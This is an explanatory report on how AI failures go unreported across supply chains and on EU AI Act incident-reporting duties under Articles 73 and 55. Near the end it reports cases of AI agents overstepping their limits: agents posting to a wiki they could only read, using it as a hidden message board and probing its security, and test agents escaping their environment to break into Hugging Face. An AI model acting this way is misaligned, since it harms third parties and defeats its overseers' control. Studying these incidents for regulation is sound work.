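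Another option is to keep complete logs briefly, and for longer if an investigation begins. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend similar arrangements, with longer retention where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, for example when an agent helps with financial decisions or can make purchases. A 30-day limit is long enough for a user who complains the same afternoon, but if the customer discovers the lost $270 on day 40, the log may already be gone. Some approved business customers have agreements under which the developer stores nothing by default, which may make a full investigation impossible.

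The EU's code of practice tells providers to keep their documentation of serious incidents for at least five years, but they may have deleted the original conversation before anyone recognised the incident. According to act legal, the Commission wants providers to track relevant information before incidents happen, because it is easily lost or overwritten.

Removing names and other personal details makes records safer to share, though Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can sometimes recover sensitive information from redacted data. Redaction can also remove the detail that triggered the failure. If a hiring assistant rejects applicants with certain surnames, a record that calls every applicant "Person A" will no longer reproduce the failure. A developer could rerun the original record internally and give outsiders only the redacted version and the failure rate, but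 outsiders would then have to trust the developer's result.

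## What is lost between developers, deploying businesses and users

Even a complete record of a failure is useless to an engineer who never receives it. Several companies often build an AI product together, and each holds a different part of the record.

In an invented example, a bank's website has a chatbot that a software vendor built on a developer's model, which the vendor rents through a cloud host. Before each answer, the vendor's software searches the bank's document library and gives the model any passages that look relevant. The library contains a 2020 leaflet about a scheme that let borrowers skip mortgage payments. A line at the top says the scheme has closed. The model's answers usually reflect such lines, but since a recent update they often don't when a long table follows the line.

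A customer who is short of money asks whether she can skip this month's payment. The software retrieves the leaflet, and the chatbot replies that she can skip the payment without a fee or any effect on her credit record. She skips it, and the bank charges her a fee and reports the missed payment. When the software doesn't retrieve the leaflet, customers get correct advice.

### What each party sees

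| Party | What it can see | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | The chatbot's answer, the fee and the mark on her credit record | The leaflet, the system prompt and the names of the companies behind the chatbot |
| Bank | Her complaint, her account, the leaflet and its current mortgage rules | Changes to the model and other companies' cases |
| Vendor | The system prompt, the search results and any conversations it logs | Her account, and therefore the harm |
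| Cloud host | Traffic, error rates and sometimes stored conversations | The bank's current rules, and therefore that the answer was wrong |
| Developer | Its own update and test results | The leaflet, the harm and usually the conversation |

The customer, bank, vendor, cloud host and developer together have everything an investigator would need, but some of it is lost at each handover. The customer complains about the fee and may not have saved the conversation. The bank's support desk files the case as a fee dispute, refunds her and closes it. If the bank does contact the vendor, it leaves out her account details, which are the evidence that the advice did harm. The vendor finds the old leaflet, deletes it and considers the problem solved. If it tells the cloud host anything, it will probably say something too vague to help the developer much, such as that the model sometimes misreads documents.

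If the bank passed half of such cases to the vendor, the vendor passed half of those to the host, and the host passed half of those to the developer, one in eight would reach the developer.

Chains like this are hard to study from outside. In *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started with 36 large model developers and used automated searches to extract business relationships from more than 13,000 public documents. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping the ones that rarely appeared. But public documents leave out private deals, and the map is most complete around the large developers. A contract between a regional bank and a small vendor would probably be missing, so a regulator who learned of a fault in a model couldn't rely on the map to find every affected bank.

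### Why the information stops

Some of the loss is deliberate, because vendors treat their system prompts as trade secrets and banks have to protect their customers' data. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) argues that companies in a supply chain keep knowledge of risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. It adds that a company may not know it has created a risk, and that some risks arise only when several companies' technologies interact. The leaflet is an example of such an interaction, since neither the old document nor the updated model would have misled anyone without the other.

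Companies also can't easily tell whose fault a failure is. Each one can add its own instructions to the model, and *Position is Power* (2025) points out that an organisation whose model becomes biased can't determine whether the cause is its own prompt, an earlier company's prompt or a combination. A case study in *AI Supply Chains* (2025) describes a company that must explain its predictions but can't probe the models it bought. It has to build its explanation on other companies' explanations, and the result can become less accurate with each layer. Different faults can also produce the same wrong sentence, and *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) points out that outputs don't show which component caused them.

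This uncertainty makes it easy to leave the problem to someone else. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) cites research in which engineers thought that important ethical responsibilities lay elsewhere in the supply chain. Fear of liability has a similar effect, and a vendor that reports the failure may also lose the bank's business. A support desk that refunds the fee avoids both risks and meets its own targets.

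Developers don't seem to have built much to compensate. Sidhu and colleagues reviewed the published safety frameworks of 11 AI companies and found that only Microsoft's and NVIDIA's mentioned what they call downstream attribution. NVIDIA uses a watermark to identify AI-generated output, and Microsoft offers its customers a monitoring tool. A developer wouldn't learn about the leaflet from either. The companies may do more in private.

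### Silent updates

The bank's chatbot began to fail after an update that neither the bank nor the vendor knew about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined how well nine developers and seven cloud hosts document such changes. All nine developers offer versioned model names, but only two publish a central list of which version each general name currently refers to. The name "deepseek-chat" covered ten successive releases in 19 months. Only two developers flagged safety-relevant changes in their release notes. One researcher did the scoring from public documents and standard access to the models, so the results don't show what developers tell large customers privately.

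The cloud host adds another layer between the developer and the user. By default, Microsoft's version of OpenAI's service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's cloud listed it for another 143 days. A vendor that reported a fault in June could therefore have been using a model that its developer no longer offered directly.

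A deployer can test for changes itself, but the results are hard to interpret. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, gave 25 programming prompts to seven Claude models, three to five times each. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed a safety test the next. They took this as a sign of a silent change, but it could also have been chance. If the model had always written unsafe code in one run in ten, five runs would include at least one failure 41% of the time. Chishti and colleagues acknowledge that, without more information from the developer, a deployer can't tell changes in the model, its safety policies or its servers from ordinary randomness.

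### Five cases that look unrelated

Suppose the same update causes one complaint at each of five deployers in May:

| Deployer | What its chatbot got wrong | The deployer's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Bank | Offered a closed payment scheme | Somebody forgot to delete a leaflet |
| Insurer | Quoted flood cover that had expired | The customer had an old policy |
| Hospital | Told a patient to fast for too long | Staff had uploaded two versions of the guidance |
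| University | Gave last year's application deadline | The admissions office was behind on updates |
| Electricity company | Promised a discontinued discount | The search tool was badly configured |

All five explanations can be true. But once each deployer has removed the old document and its chatbot has stopped making the mistake, the best evidence of a fault in the model is gone.

None of the deployers has a good statistical reason to look further. If a typical deployer gets a complaint about a misread document once every ten months, a single complaint in May isn't unusual. The total might not alert the developer either. With 1,000 such deployers, a normal month would bring about 100 of these complaints, and five more would be hard to notice.

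The developer could recognise the pattern if the complaints mentioned that the documents had been withdrawn. Suppose only one complaint a month normally involves a withdrawn document. The five new cases bring May's total to six, and under the Poisson assumption used earlier, six or more would occur by chance in about one month in 1,700. The developer also knows that all five cases followed its update, which no deployer knows.

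But the complaints have to reach the developer. If each of the five has a one-in-eight chance of doing so, there is a 51% chance that none does and only a 12% chance that at least two do.

Outside researchers are poorly placed to find such patterns instead. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on how much they disclose. The average was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024, although many of the criteria had changed. Companies disclosed especially little about how people use their models after release and what effects that use has.

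### Open-weight models

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can download and run the model. If the bank's vendor had used such a model, the developer might not know the vendor existed. The developer would have no logs of the bank's conversations and no customer account it could use to send a warning. It could publish a corrected version, but it couldn't replace the copies people had already downloaded.

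The vendor might also have changed the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) reports that a large and growing number of companies and individuals modify other developers' models. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* explains that records of which model descends from which are often incomplete, and proposes reconstructing them from the models' configuration files. The reconstructed records could show which models might share a fault, but not which banks use them.

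Companies that host a model can also introduce differences. Abraham and Bucknall found that Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a compressed number format, while Groq doesn't disclose the format it uses for the same weights.

In one respect, though, open weights make failures easier to investigate. A vendor that runs its own copy can keep the exact version that failed, and engineers can rerun it as often as they like without the developer changing it. They can also publish what they find without the developer's help. The developer may learn of the fault from what they publish, but only if someone investigates it.

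### Who keeps the conversation

When a developer or cloud host runs the model, the contract determines whether anyone can look up a conversation later. In late 2026, these terms varied widely even within one company.

OpenAI logs business customers' prompts and replies for up to 30 days by default to detect abuse, but it can approve customers for arrangements that keep the text out of these logs. Anthropic's policy is a little less clear. In *How long do you store my organization’s data?*, Anthropic promises to delete inputs and outputs within 30 days, with some exceptions. In *API and data retention*, its documentation for programmers, it says it doesn't keep conversations by default, except for its most capable models. For those, *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a compulsory 30-day retention period from June 2026.

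Many large customers objected to that rule. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes Anthropic's response, a system that stores the text in the customer's own cloud account. Anthropic planned to make the system broadly available in autumn 2026 and, until then, to let eligible customers avoid retention on some models. OpenAI announced a similar system, Private Safety Processing, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026).

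| Arrangement | Where the text is | What the developer learns |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI's logs, for up to 30 days | It may have the text |
| OpenAI, zero retention | Not in OpenAI's logs, with rare exceptions | Results of automated checks |
| OpenAI, zero retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | An alert's category and severity |
| Anthropic, most capable models | Anthropic's systems, for 30 days | Staff can read it only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag |
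| The same models through Amazon Bedrock or Google's own platform | The cloud provider's systems | The text stays with the cloud provider |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | The customer's cloud account, if the customer chooses | Alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to review them |

Similarly, according to a reply on Microsoft Q&A (2025), Microsoft's cloud service may keep prompts for up to 30 days, but OpenAI can't access them.

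A bank that wants OpenAI to store and process its conversations in Europe has to use one of four special arrangements, all of which limit what OpenAI keeps or what its staff can read. European banks with strict rules about data location are therefore among the customers whose AI failures OpenAI is least able to investigate.

The automated checks would catch few of the failures that aren't reported to developers. Anthropic's new system looks for serious misuse, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons work and stolen passwords. OpenAI's also covers agents that exceed their authority. A polite but wrong answer about a mortgage would probably not trigger either.

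These arrangements also don't oblige the customer to tell the developer about bad answers. OpenAI's customers can choose whether to share information about an alert, and Anthropic lets the customer decide how to respond to one. OpenAI makes customers who opt out of its logs responsible for any reports the law requires, but this doesn't oblige them to notify OpenAI. The bank has good reasons to want these terms, since its conversations contain people's debts and account details, but the terms leave the developer dependent on the bank's willingness to share.

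### What the law requires companies to tell each other

The EU AI Act requires a fair amount of information to pass down the chain. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) traces it for a hiring tool. The model's developer gives documentation to the company that builds the tool. That company gives the deployer instructions for use, and the deployer tells applicants what part the AI played in the decision. Article 53 requires the developer to document the model's capabilities and limitations and keep the documentation up to date. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty unless the model poses systemic risk.

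Less information has to travel back up. Article 26(5) gives the deployer of a high-risk system three main duties:

- It must monitor the system by following the instructions for use and, where relevant, inform the provider.
- If it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay, and stop using the system.
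- If it identifies a serious incident, it must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

Article 72 requires the provider to actively collect and analyse data on how its high-risk system performs throughout its life, including data that deployers may supply. In principle, this could reveal the pattern across five deployers, provided they all bought the system from the same vendor.

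These rules probably wouldn't apply to the invented bank, because a chatbot that answers general questions about mortgages isn't normally high-risk. The chatbot would be high-risk if the bank used it to assess people's creditworthiness. Even then, a bank counts as meeting the Act's monitoring duty if it follows the financial sector's own rules on internal governance.

The "provider" in both articles is the company that supplies the high-risk system, which here is the vendor. Neither article requires the vendor to tell the developer of the underlying model. The EU's voluntary code of practice suggests that developers of the most capable models tell downstream companies and users about their reporting channels, but those companies don't have to use them.

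California's SB 53 has no equivalent of Article 26(5), so a bank or vendor that only uses a model has no duty to report anything to the developer or the state.

### Ways to reduce the loss

A shared incident number is probably the easiest improvement to make. Sidhu and colleagues propose that whoever receives a first report should give it a number that later reports can cite. The bank, vendor, host and developer could all attach the same number to what they know about the customer's complaint. The number by itself contains no confidential information, and it keeps the developer from counting one failure several times.

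The number would be more useful alongside an exact model version. Abraham and Bucknall note that the hosting company Replicate already identifies each deployment by a hash, a code calculated from its contents, so anyone can check whether two reports concern the same deployment. But nobody can use a number to recover a conversation that everyone has deleted, and it doesn't help with a case that the support desk never forwards.

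Contracts could set deadlines for forwarding complaints. Suppose the developer keeps conversations for 30 days and the customer complains on day 15. If the bank and the vendor each take two weeks to pass on the complaint, it reaches the developer on day 43, after the developer has deleted the conversation. If the contracts give each of them one week, it arrives by day 29. Companies will worry that sending a notice amounts to admitting fault. The contract could state that it doesn't, although this wouldn't stop the customer from using the notice in court. The terms will also depend on bargaining power. Hopkins and colleagues note that large business customers can have considerable influence over model developers, whereas a small vendor will usually have to accept standard terms.

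Developers should also notify the businesses that deploy their models when something changes. Abraham and Bucknall propose that developers disclose changes to components such as system prompts, filters and routing within a fixed period, and retest a model when its capabilities or refusals change substantially. A notice about the update might have led the bank's vendor to check how the new version handled old documents. The researchers haven't settled how large a change should count as substantial, and they warn that developers could tune their models to do well on the tests used to measure it.

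Pooled reporting would give deployers the view across companies that they lack. An independent body could collect short, anonymised reports and look for matches. There is some precedent for such cooperation, as the security chiefs of the largest US banks helped Anthropic design its new storage system through a joint organisation. But a pool of banks alone would contain just one of the five cases in May. A pool for everyone who uses a particular model would contain all five, but its members would include direct competitors. A detailed report about an old mortgage scheme could identify the bank even without its name. Somebody would also have to pay for staff to read the reports.

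Users could instead report directly to the developer, which would avoid all three handovers. The bank would have to tell customers whose model it uses, and might not want to. The customer could share her messages but not the leaflet or the bank's current rules, and without those the chatbot's answer looks reasonable. Most of the complaints would probably be about the bank's fees, not the model. A direct channel would work better if the report button also sent the incident number and model version, so that the developer could ask the vendor for the rest.

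Developers might also extend their automated systems for detecting misuse. OpenAI's system already analyses text in storage that the customer controls and sends OpenAI only a category and a severity rating. In principle, a similar system could count answers that rely on withdrawn documents, and the developer could compare the counts across customers without reading any conversations. However, customers who accepted monitoring for cyberattacks may not accept it for this purpose.

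It would also cost them money. Customers who store the data themselves under Anthropic's system have to pay their cloud provider for storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* adds that regulated companies will need their own staff to handle the alerts.

Chishti and colleagues recommend that deployers keep a set of tests for their own highest risks and run it before adopting an update, or repeatedly if the developer makes changes without notice. The bank's vendor could add the customer's question and the old leaflet to such a set without sharing any data. That would protect the bank's customers if the fault came back, but the insurer, the hospital, the university and the electricity company would still have to discover it for themselves.

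## The EU AI Act's serious-incident duties

Companies in a supply chain can mostly decide for themselves which complaints to pass on. The EU AI Act removes that choice for certain severe outcomes. Article 3(49), which appears in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of these:

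- (a) a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- (b) a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, such as a power grid
- (c) a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights, such as the rules against discrimination
- (d) serious harm to property or the environment

Most context-dependent failures would count as malfunctions. According to Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance*, the Commission's draft guidance counts misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy and unexpected behaviour as malfunctions. But few context-dependent failures lead to any of the four outcomes that make an incident serious. A near miss doesn't count, and the airline customer's loss of $270 almost certainly doesn't either.

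Two duties use this definition. Article 73 covers providers of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring tools. Article 55 covers providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, such as those behind ChatGPT. In late 2026, only the Article 55 duty has any practical effect.

### Article 73: high-risk systems

The National Law Review's *What to Know About the European Commission’s Draft Guidelines* describes two ways an AI system can be high-risk under the Act. The first covers AI that is itself a product under EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if the product needs an outside assessment before sale. The second depends on what the system is for and covers eight areas listed in Annex III, including employment, education, essential services and law enforcement.

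Whether Article 73 applies to a product depends on the purpose the provider intends. Mondaq's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* explains that the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation establish this purpose. The provider's own description of a product therefore has a large influence on whether the article covers it.

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives the full text of the duty, which works as follows:

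1. The provider becomes aware of a serious incident. In some cases, the deployer's awareness counts instead.
2. The provider must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. If someone has died, suspecting a link is enough.
3. Even if it is still investigating, the provider must report within 15 days of becoming aware. The limit is 10 days for a death, and two days for a disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement" (roughly, a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states).
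4. The report goes to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products on sale, in the country where the incident occurred. It can be incomplete at first.
5. The provider investigates, assesses the risk and takes corrective action.
6. The authority takes appropriate measures within seven days of receiving the report. It also has to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not it has acted.

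The provider has to connect the system to the harm, but it doesn't have to know why the system failed. If an AI medical assistant's wrong advice injures a patient, the provider must report the injury even if nobody has realised that the assistant gives such advice only in long conversations. Authorities therefore learn of the harm sooner, but the first report may not mention the context that led to the failure.

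Under Article 73, a provider also may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the incident's causes until it has told the authorities. This rule could make context-dependent failures easier to reproduce, but it covers only changes made as part of an investigation. A vendor that had already removed an outdated document while handling an ordinary complaint wouldn't have broken it.

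The duty is narrower where other EU reporting laws apply. For an Annex III system whose provider already has equivalent reporting obligations, Article 73 requires reports only of fundamental-rights breaches, category (c) in the definition. The same limit applies to AI that is a medical device or a safety component of one. This saves companies from reporting the same injury twice, but it also means that deaths and injuries involving medical AI go to the medical-device authorities and don't appear in the AI Act reports.

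### The draft guidance

Article 73 required the Commission to issue guidance by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft about eight weeks late, on 26 September, and took comments until 7 November. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* lists the draft's stated purposes for reporting, including early warning for authorities, accountability for providers and timely correction.

The draft is most helpful on indirect harm. Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting Serious AI Incidents* describes two examples. In one, an AI system analyses medical data incorrectly, and a doctor who relies on the analysis harms the patient. In the other, a system wrongly rates someone as a poor credit risk, and the lender refuses the loan. Although a human makes the final decision in both cases, the link to the AI system is close enough to require a report. Without this reading,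 providers could avoid most reports by arguing that their systems only advise.

Article 3(49) sets no minimum number of people that a rights breach must affect, so one unlawful rejection could arguably be enough. *Serious incident reporting*, a guide by the software vendor Standard Intelligence, gives the examples of recruitment systems that discriminate by ethnicity or gender across a significant number of applicants, and credit scoring that rejects everyone from certain neighbourhoods. A provider that follows these examples might wait for evidence of a pattern, which takes much longer to find when the failure depends on an unusual context.

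As of early December 2026, the European Commission does not seem to have published the final guidance. In November 2025, it still listed the guidance among the documents it was preparing, and Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026. The delay matters less because the high-risk rules have also been delayed.

### What the 2026 Omnibus delayed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the AI Act, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). It postponed the main high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

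It is unclear whether this delay covers Article 73. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that provisions not yet in force began to apply on 2 August 2026 unless the Omnibus postponed them. On that reading, providers of hiring tools have had to report serious incidents since that date.

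Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, and Article 6 defines which systems are high-risk. Nearly all of Article 6 is postponed because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III. Until December 2027, a hiring tool isn't legally high-risk, so Article 73 doesn't require its provider to report serious incidents.

Article 111(2), as amended, supports the same conclusion. For high-risk systems that were on the market before the new Chapter III dates, the Act, including Article 73, applies to operators only if they significantly change the system's design after those dates. These systems include every hiring tool on sale in December 2026.

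Other parts of the Omnibus fit this reading. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on post-market monitoring, another Chapter IX duty, which would be odd if providers had to comply a year earlier. New rules for machinery must reflect several high-risk provisions, including Article 73, by 2 August 2028. According to the Omnibus, this date is meant to match the start of the relevant high-risk rules.

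Article 73 is therefore formally in force, but the best reading is that no provider has to report under it before 2 December 2027. A court could disagree on the ground that the legislators could easily have postponed Article 73 too and chose not to, but it would have to explain how a provider can have duties for a high-risk system before any system is high-risk. The deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is in Section 3 of Chapter III, which the Omnibus expressly postponed.

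Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that a company that lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without new obligations, as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore remain outside Article 73 indefinitely. The main exception is for systems intended for public authorities, which must comply by 2 August 2030.

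The amended Act doesn't specify whether replacing the language model inside a hiring tool counts as a significant change in design. If it does, an update from the model's developer could give the tool's vendor a reporting duty, perhaps without the vendor knowing that the model has changed.

### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55(1)(c) requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track, document and report serious incidents, along with possible corrective measures. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises such models, and where appropriate to national authorities. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, though providers have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market by then. The Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover.

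The Act requires these reports "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in days. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice does set deadlines, which act legal lists. They are mostly the same as those in Article 73.

| Event | Article 73 | Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement | 2 days | No separate limit |
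| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | Not listed | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
| Breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days, unless widespread | 15 days |

The Code's cybersecurity category covers breaches that Article 3(49) doesn't mention. Its health category explicitly includes mental health, which matters for chatbots.

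After the first report, a provider updates the AI Office every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, then sends a final report within 60 days of resolving it. If the incident takes 12 weeks to resolve, the final report could arrive almost five months after the first. A provider can combine similar incidents in one report if it meets the deadline for the earliest incident. This could help with context-dependent failures, since a shared trigger might be hard to spot across ten separate reports.

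The Code also requires signatories to consider near misses, which the Act never mentions. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) identifies three places where it does so. Signatories use near misses to identify systemic risks, and must reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model if near misses suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. But a near miss by itself doesn't require a report to the AI Office. It would reach the authorities mainly as part of a pattern connected to a serious incident.

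OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the Code in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the reporting terms, and Meta refused to sign. A company that doesn't sign must still obey Article 55. It hasn't agreed to report within a set number of days, but it would have to show in some other way that it reported without undue delay.

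To reassure companies that fear liability, the Code states that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to EU data protection law, under which notifying the authorities of a data breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but it doubts whether the principle will hold in practice.

### Who receives the reports, and how many there are

The Omnibus gives the AI Office a larger role once the high-risk rules start. The Office becomes the only supervisor of systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions to the first group include regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems used by police, courts and banks.

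Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that these providers will send their serious-incident reports to the AI Office rather than national authorities. The Article 73 deadlines stay the same. The AI Office then forwards the information to the country where the provider or its legal representative is based. If an Irish provider's system harms someone in Portugal, the law requires the AI Office to inform Ireland but not Portugal.

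Central reporting should make patterns easier to find. Suppose a company's hiring assistant discriminates against the same kind of applicant in Spain, Poland and Finland. Each national authority would have one report, but the AI Office would have all three, and perhaps one about the underlying model. National authorities must also notify the Commission of reports about other companies' systems, so in principle the Commission can compare every incident that meets the legal threshold.

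There doesn't seem to be a published total of reports under either article, so outsiders can't calculate a reporting rate. ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent formal requests for information to more than 30 AI providers by 1 September 2026, but these requests are not reports from companies.

On 7 September, the Commission confirmed at least one report. It concerned DseWiki, a German website for programmers that anyone can edit. Four security researchers found that between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems had made 14,666 edits there. The agents used the site to store results and leave links and answers for later agents. Some also tried to get around their own restrictions and exploit security flaws in the site. According to The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident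 of OpenAI's takeover*, the agents had permission to read the site but not to post on it.

Bénin Web TV's *OpenAI : l'UE reçoit un rapport sur un site allemand détourné* reports that OpenAI acknowledged its agents had used wikis as improvised message boards but disputed some of the researchers' interpretations.

Hennis doubts OpenAI had to report this. Nobody died, critical infrastructure kept working, and filling a little-used wiki with messages is hard to describe as serious harm to property. He suggests OpenAI had its own reasons to file, because it had just said publicly that the industry needed to improve its disclosure, and the Code made filing less of an admission. A company that wants to look cooperative may therefore report more than the law requires. But such voluntary reporting is a rather weak basis for detection, since the company can stop whenever it becomes inconvenient.

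The Commission's spokesperson declined to say when the report arrived. Hennis adds that the Commission hasn't named the article under which OpenAI filed it, and cites Reuters' finding that OpenAI's leaders knew about the episode for weeks before discussing it in public. Without the date of the report, outsiders can't judge whether OpenAI met the "without undue delay" standard.

The Code might have helped OpenAI notice the problem early. One monitoring method it suggests is watching public forums for patterns of use, and thousands of agents editing one small website is such a pattern. It isn't clear whether OpenAI was using this method or how the company first learned of the edits.

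### The inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had attacked three organisations during cybersecurity tests. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* quotes a European Commission official as saying that both companies had informed the Commission before the incidents became public.

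The Commission followed up in October. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for digital technology, called a meeting of scientific experts on 9 October. On their advice, the AI Office asked Anthropic and OpenAI for information about their security, outside evaluation and monitoring of how their models are used.

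On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. The report relied on unnamed sources. Officially, the Commission said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may have a good defence, because Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development of an AI system or model before it goes on the market, and Article 2(6) exempts models developed and used solely for scientific research. Some lawyers therefore argue that the Act doesn't cover models still in testing. A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the rules don't apply during tests but do once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

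The official's reading makes sense as policy, since a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model is on sale. But it is hard to find in the text, because Article 2(8) has no exception for escapes. Its exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but an accidental escape hardly fits the Act's definition of that term, which is temporary testing outside a laboratory to gather data about a system's intended use.

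The Commission has a better argument if the model was already on the market, because the exemption covers only testing done before then. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, say the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built on two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in the EU, OpenAI could rely on the exemption for the unreleased model but would struggle to do so for GPT-5.6 Sol.

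Bloomberg's sources mention another possible argument, that the incidents were a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The Code partly supports this, because its commitments on incidents cover a model's whole lifecycle, not just the period after release. But signing a voluntary code can't extend the law, so a court would have to decide what the exemption covers.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. This would be a serious gap, because a test that goes wrong can reveal how a model behaves with unusual tools or unexpected internet access before millions of people use it. If Bastians and Herbosch are right about the exemption, a developer could keep such a discovery to itself until after release.

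### Three failures under the two duties

The three invented examples below show the combined effect of these rules. The table assumes that the underlying models have systemic risk.

| Failure | Article 73 | Article 55 |
|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down one kind of CV | Applies from December 2027, unless the tool was already on sale | Applies now, if the model's developer learns of it |
| A medical assistant gives wrong doses after long exchanges | From August 2028, but only for breaches of fundamental rights | Applies now, if the model's developer learns of it |
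| A general chatbot reinforces a user's delusion | Doesn't apply | Applies now, and the developer often has the conversation |

The hiring tool gives unfairly low scores to CVs that mention parental leave. Most of the affected applicants are women, so this could well be unlawful sex discrimination, which is a serious incident under category (c).

Suppose one CV in 200 mentions parental leave. An employer with 1,000 applicants a year receives five such CVs. It normally rejects 80% of applicants, but the fault raises this to 95% for those five. The chance that it rejects all five is 77% with the fault and 33% without it, so the employer can't tell from its own records whether anything is wrong.

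A provider with 400 such customers could detect the discrimination much more easily. Its customers would normally reject about 1,600 of 2,000 applicants who mention parental leave, but they reject 1,900. That is nearly 17 standard deviations above the expected number, far too many to attribute to chance. However, the provider must first obtain the results from its customers and think to check parental leave. Until it does, it may be unaware of any serious incident, and no reporting deadline runs. Once it knows, it would have 15 days to report, or two if the discrimination is a widespread infringement.

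The medical assistant advises hospital doctors on doses. After about 40 messages, it stops taking account of a patient's kidney disease, which the doctor mentioned at the start. If the doctor follows its advice and the patient is seriously injured, the draft guidance would count this as a serious incident, even though the harm is indirect. If a pharmacist catches the mistake in time, it is a near miss, which Article 73 doesn't require anyone to report.

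If the assistant is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, it becomes high-risk in August 2028. Even then, the provider would report the injury under medical-device law, because Article 73 would require it to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The AI Act authorities might learn of the same fault if it affected only patients from one ethnic group, since that could be discrimination.

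The developer of the underlying model has its own duty under Article 55, and the Code would give it 15 days to report the injury. But neither the hospital nor the assistant's vendor is clearly required to tell the developer, so it might never learn that a patient was harmed, even if it has the whole conversation in its logs.

The general chatbot agrees with a user who believes that his doctors are poisoning him. Over several weeks, the user stops taking his medicine and ends up in hospital. Mondaq's *EU AI Act* explains that a system can't be high-risk under Annex III if its intended purpose isn't one of the listed uses, and general conversation isn't. Article 73 will therefore not apply to the chatbot even after December 2027. (An employer that turns the same chatbot into a hiring tool may become the provider of a high-risk system itself.)

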